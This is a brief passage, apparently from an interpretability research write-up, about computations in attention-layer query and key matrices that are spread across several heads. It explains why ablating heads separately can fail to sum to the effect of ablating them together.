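Most of the parts they found in the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend, have weights in all six heads of a layer. They consider this only indirect evidence that computations are spread over several heads, but they also traced three behaviours in one layer, including attention to the previous token, to such computations. Ablating any head involved in such a computation damages it, so the effects of ablating the heads separately need not sum to the effect of ablating them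 together, even if the computation is independent of everything else in the model.
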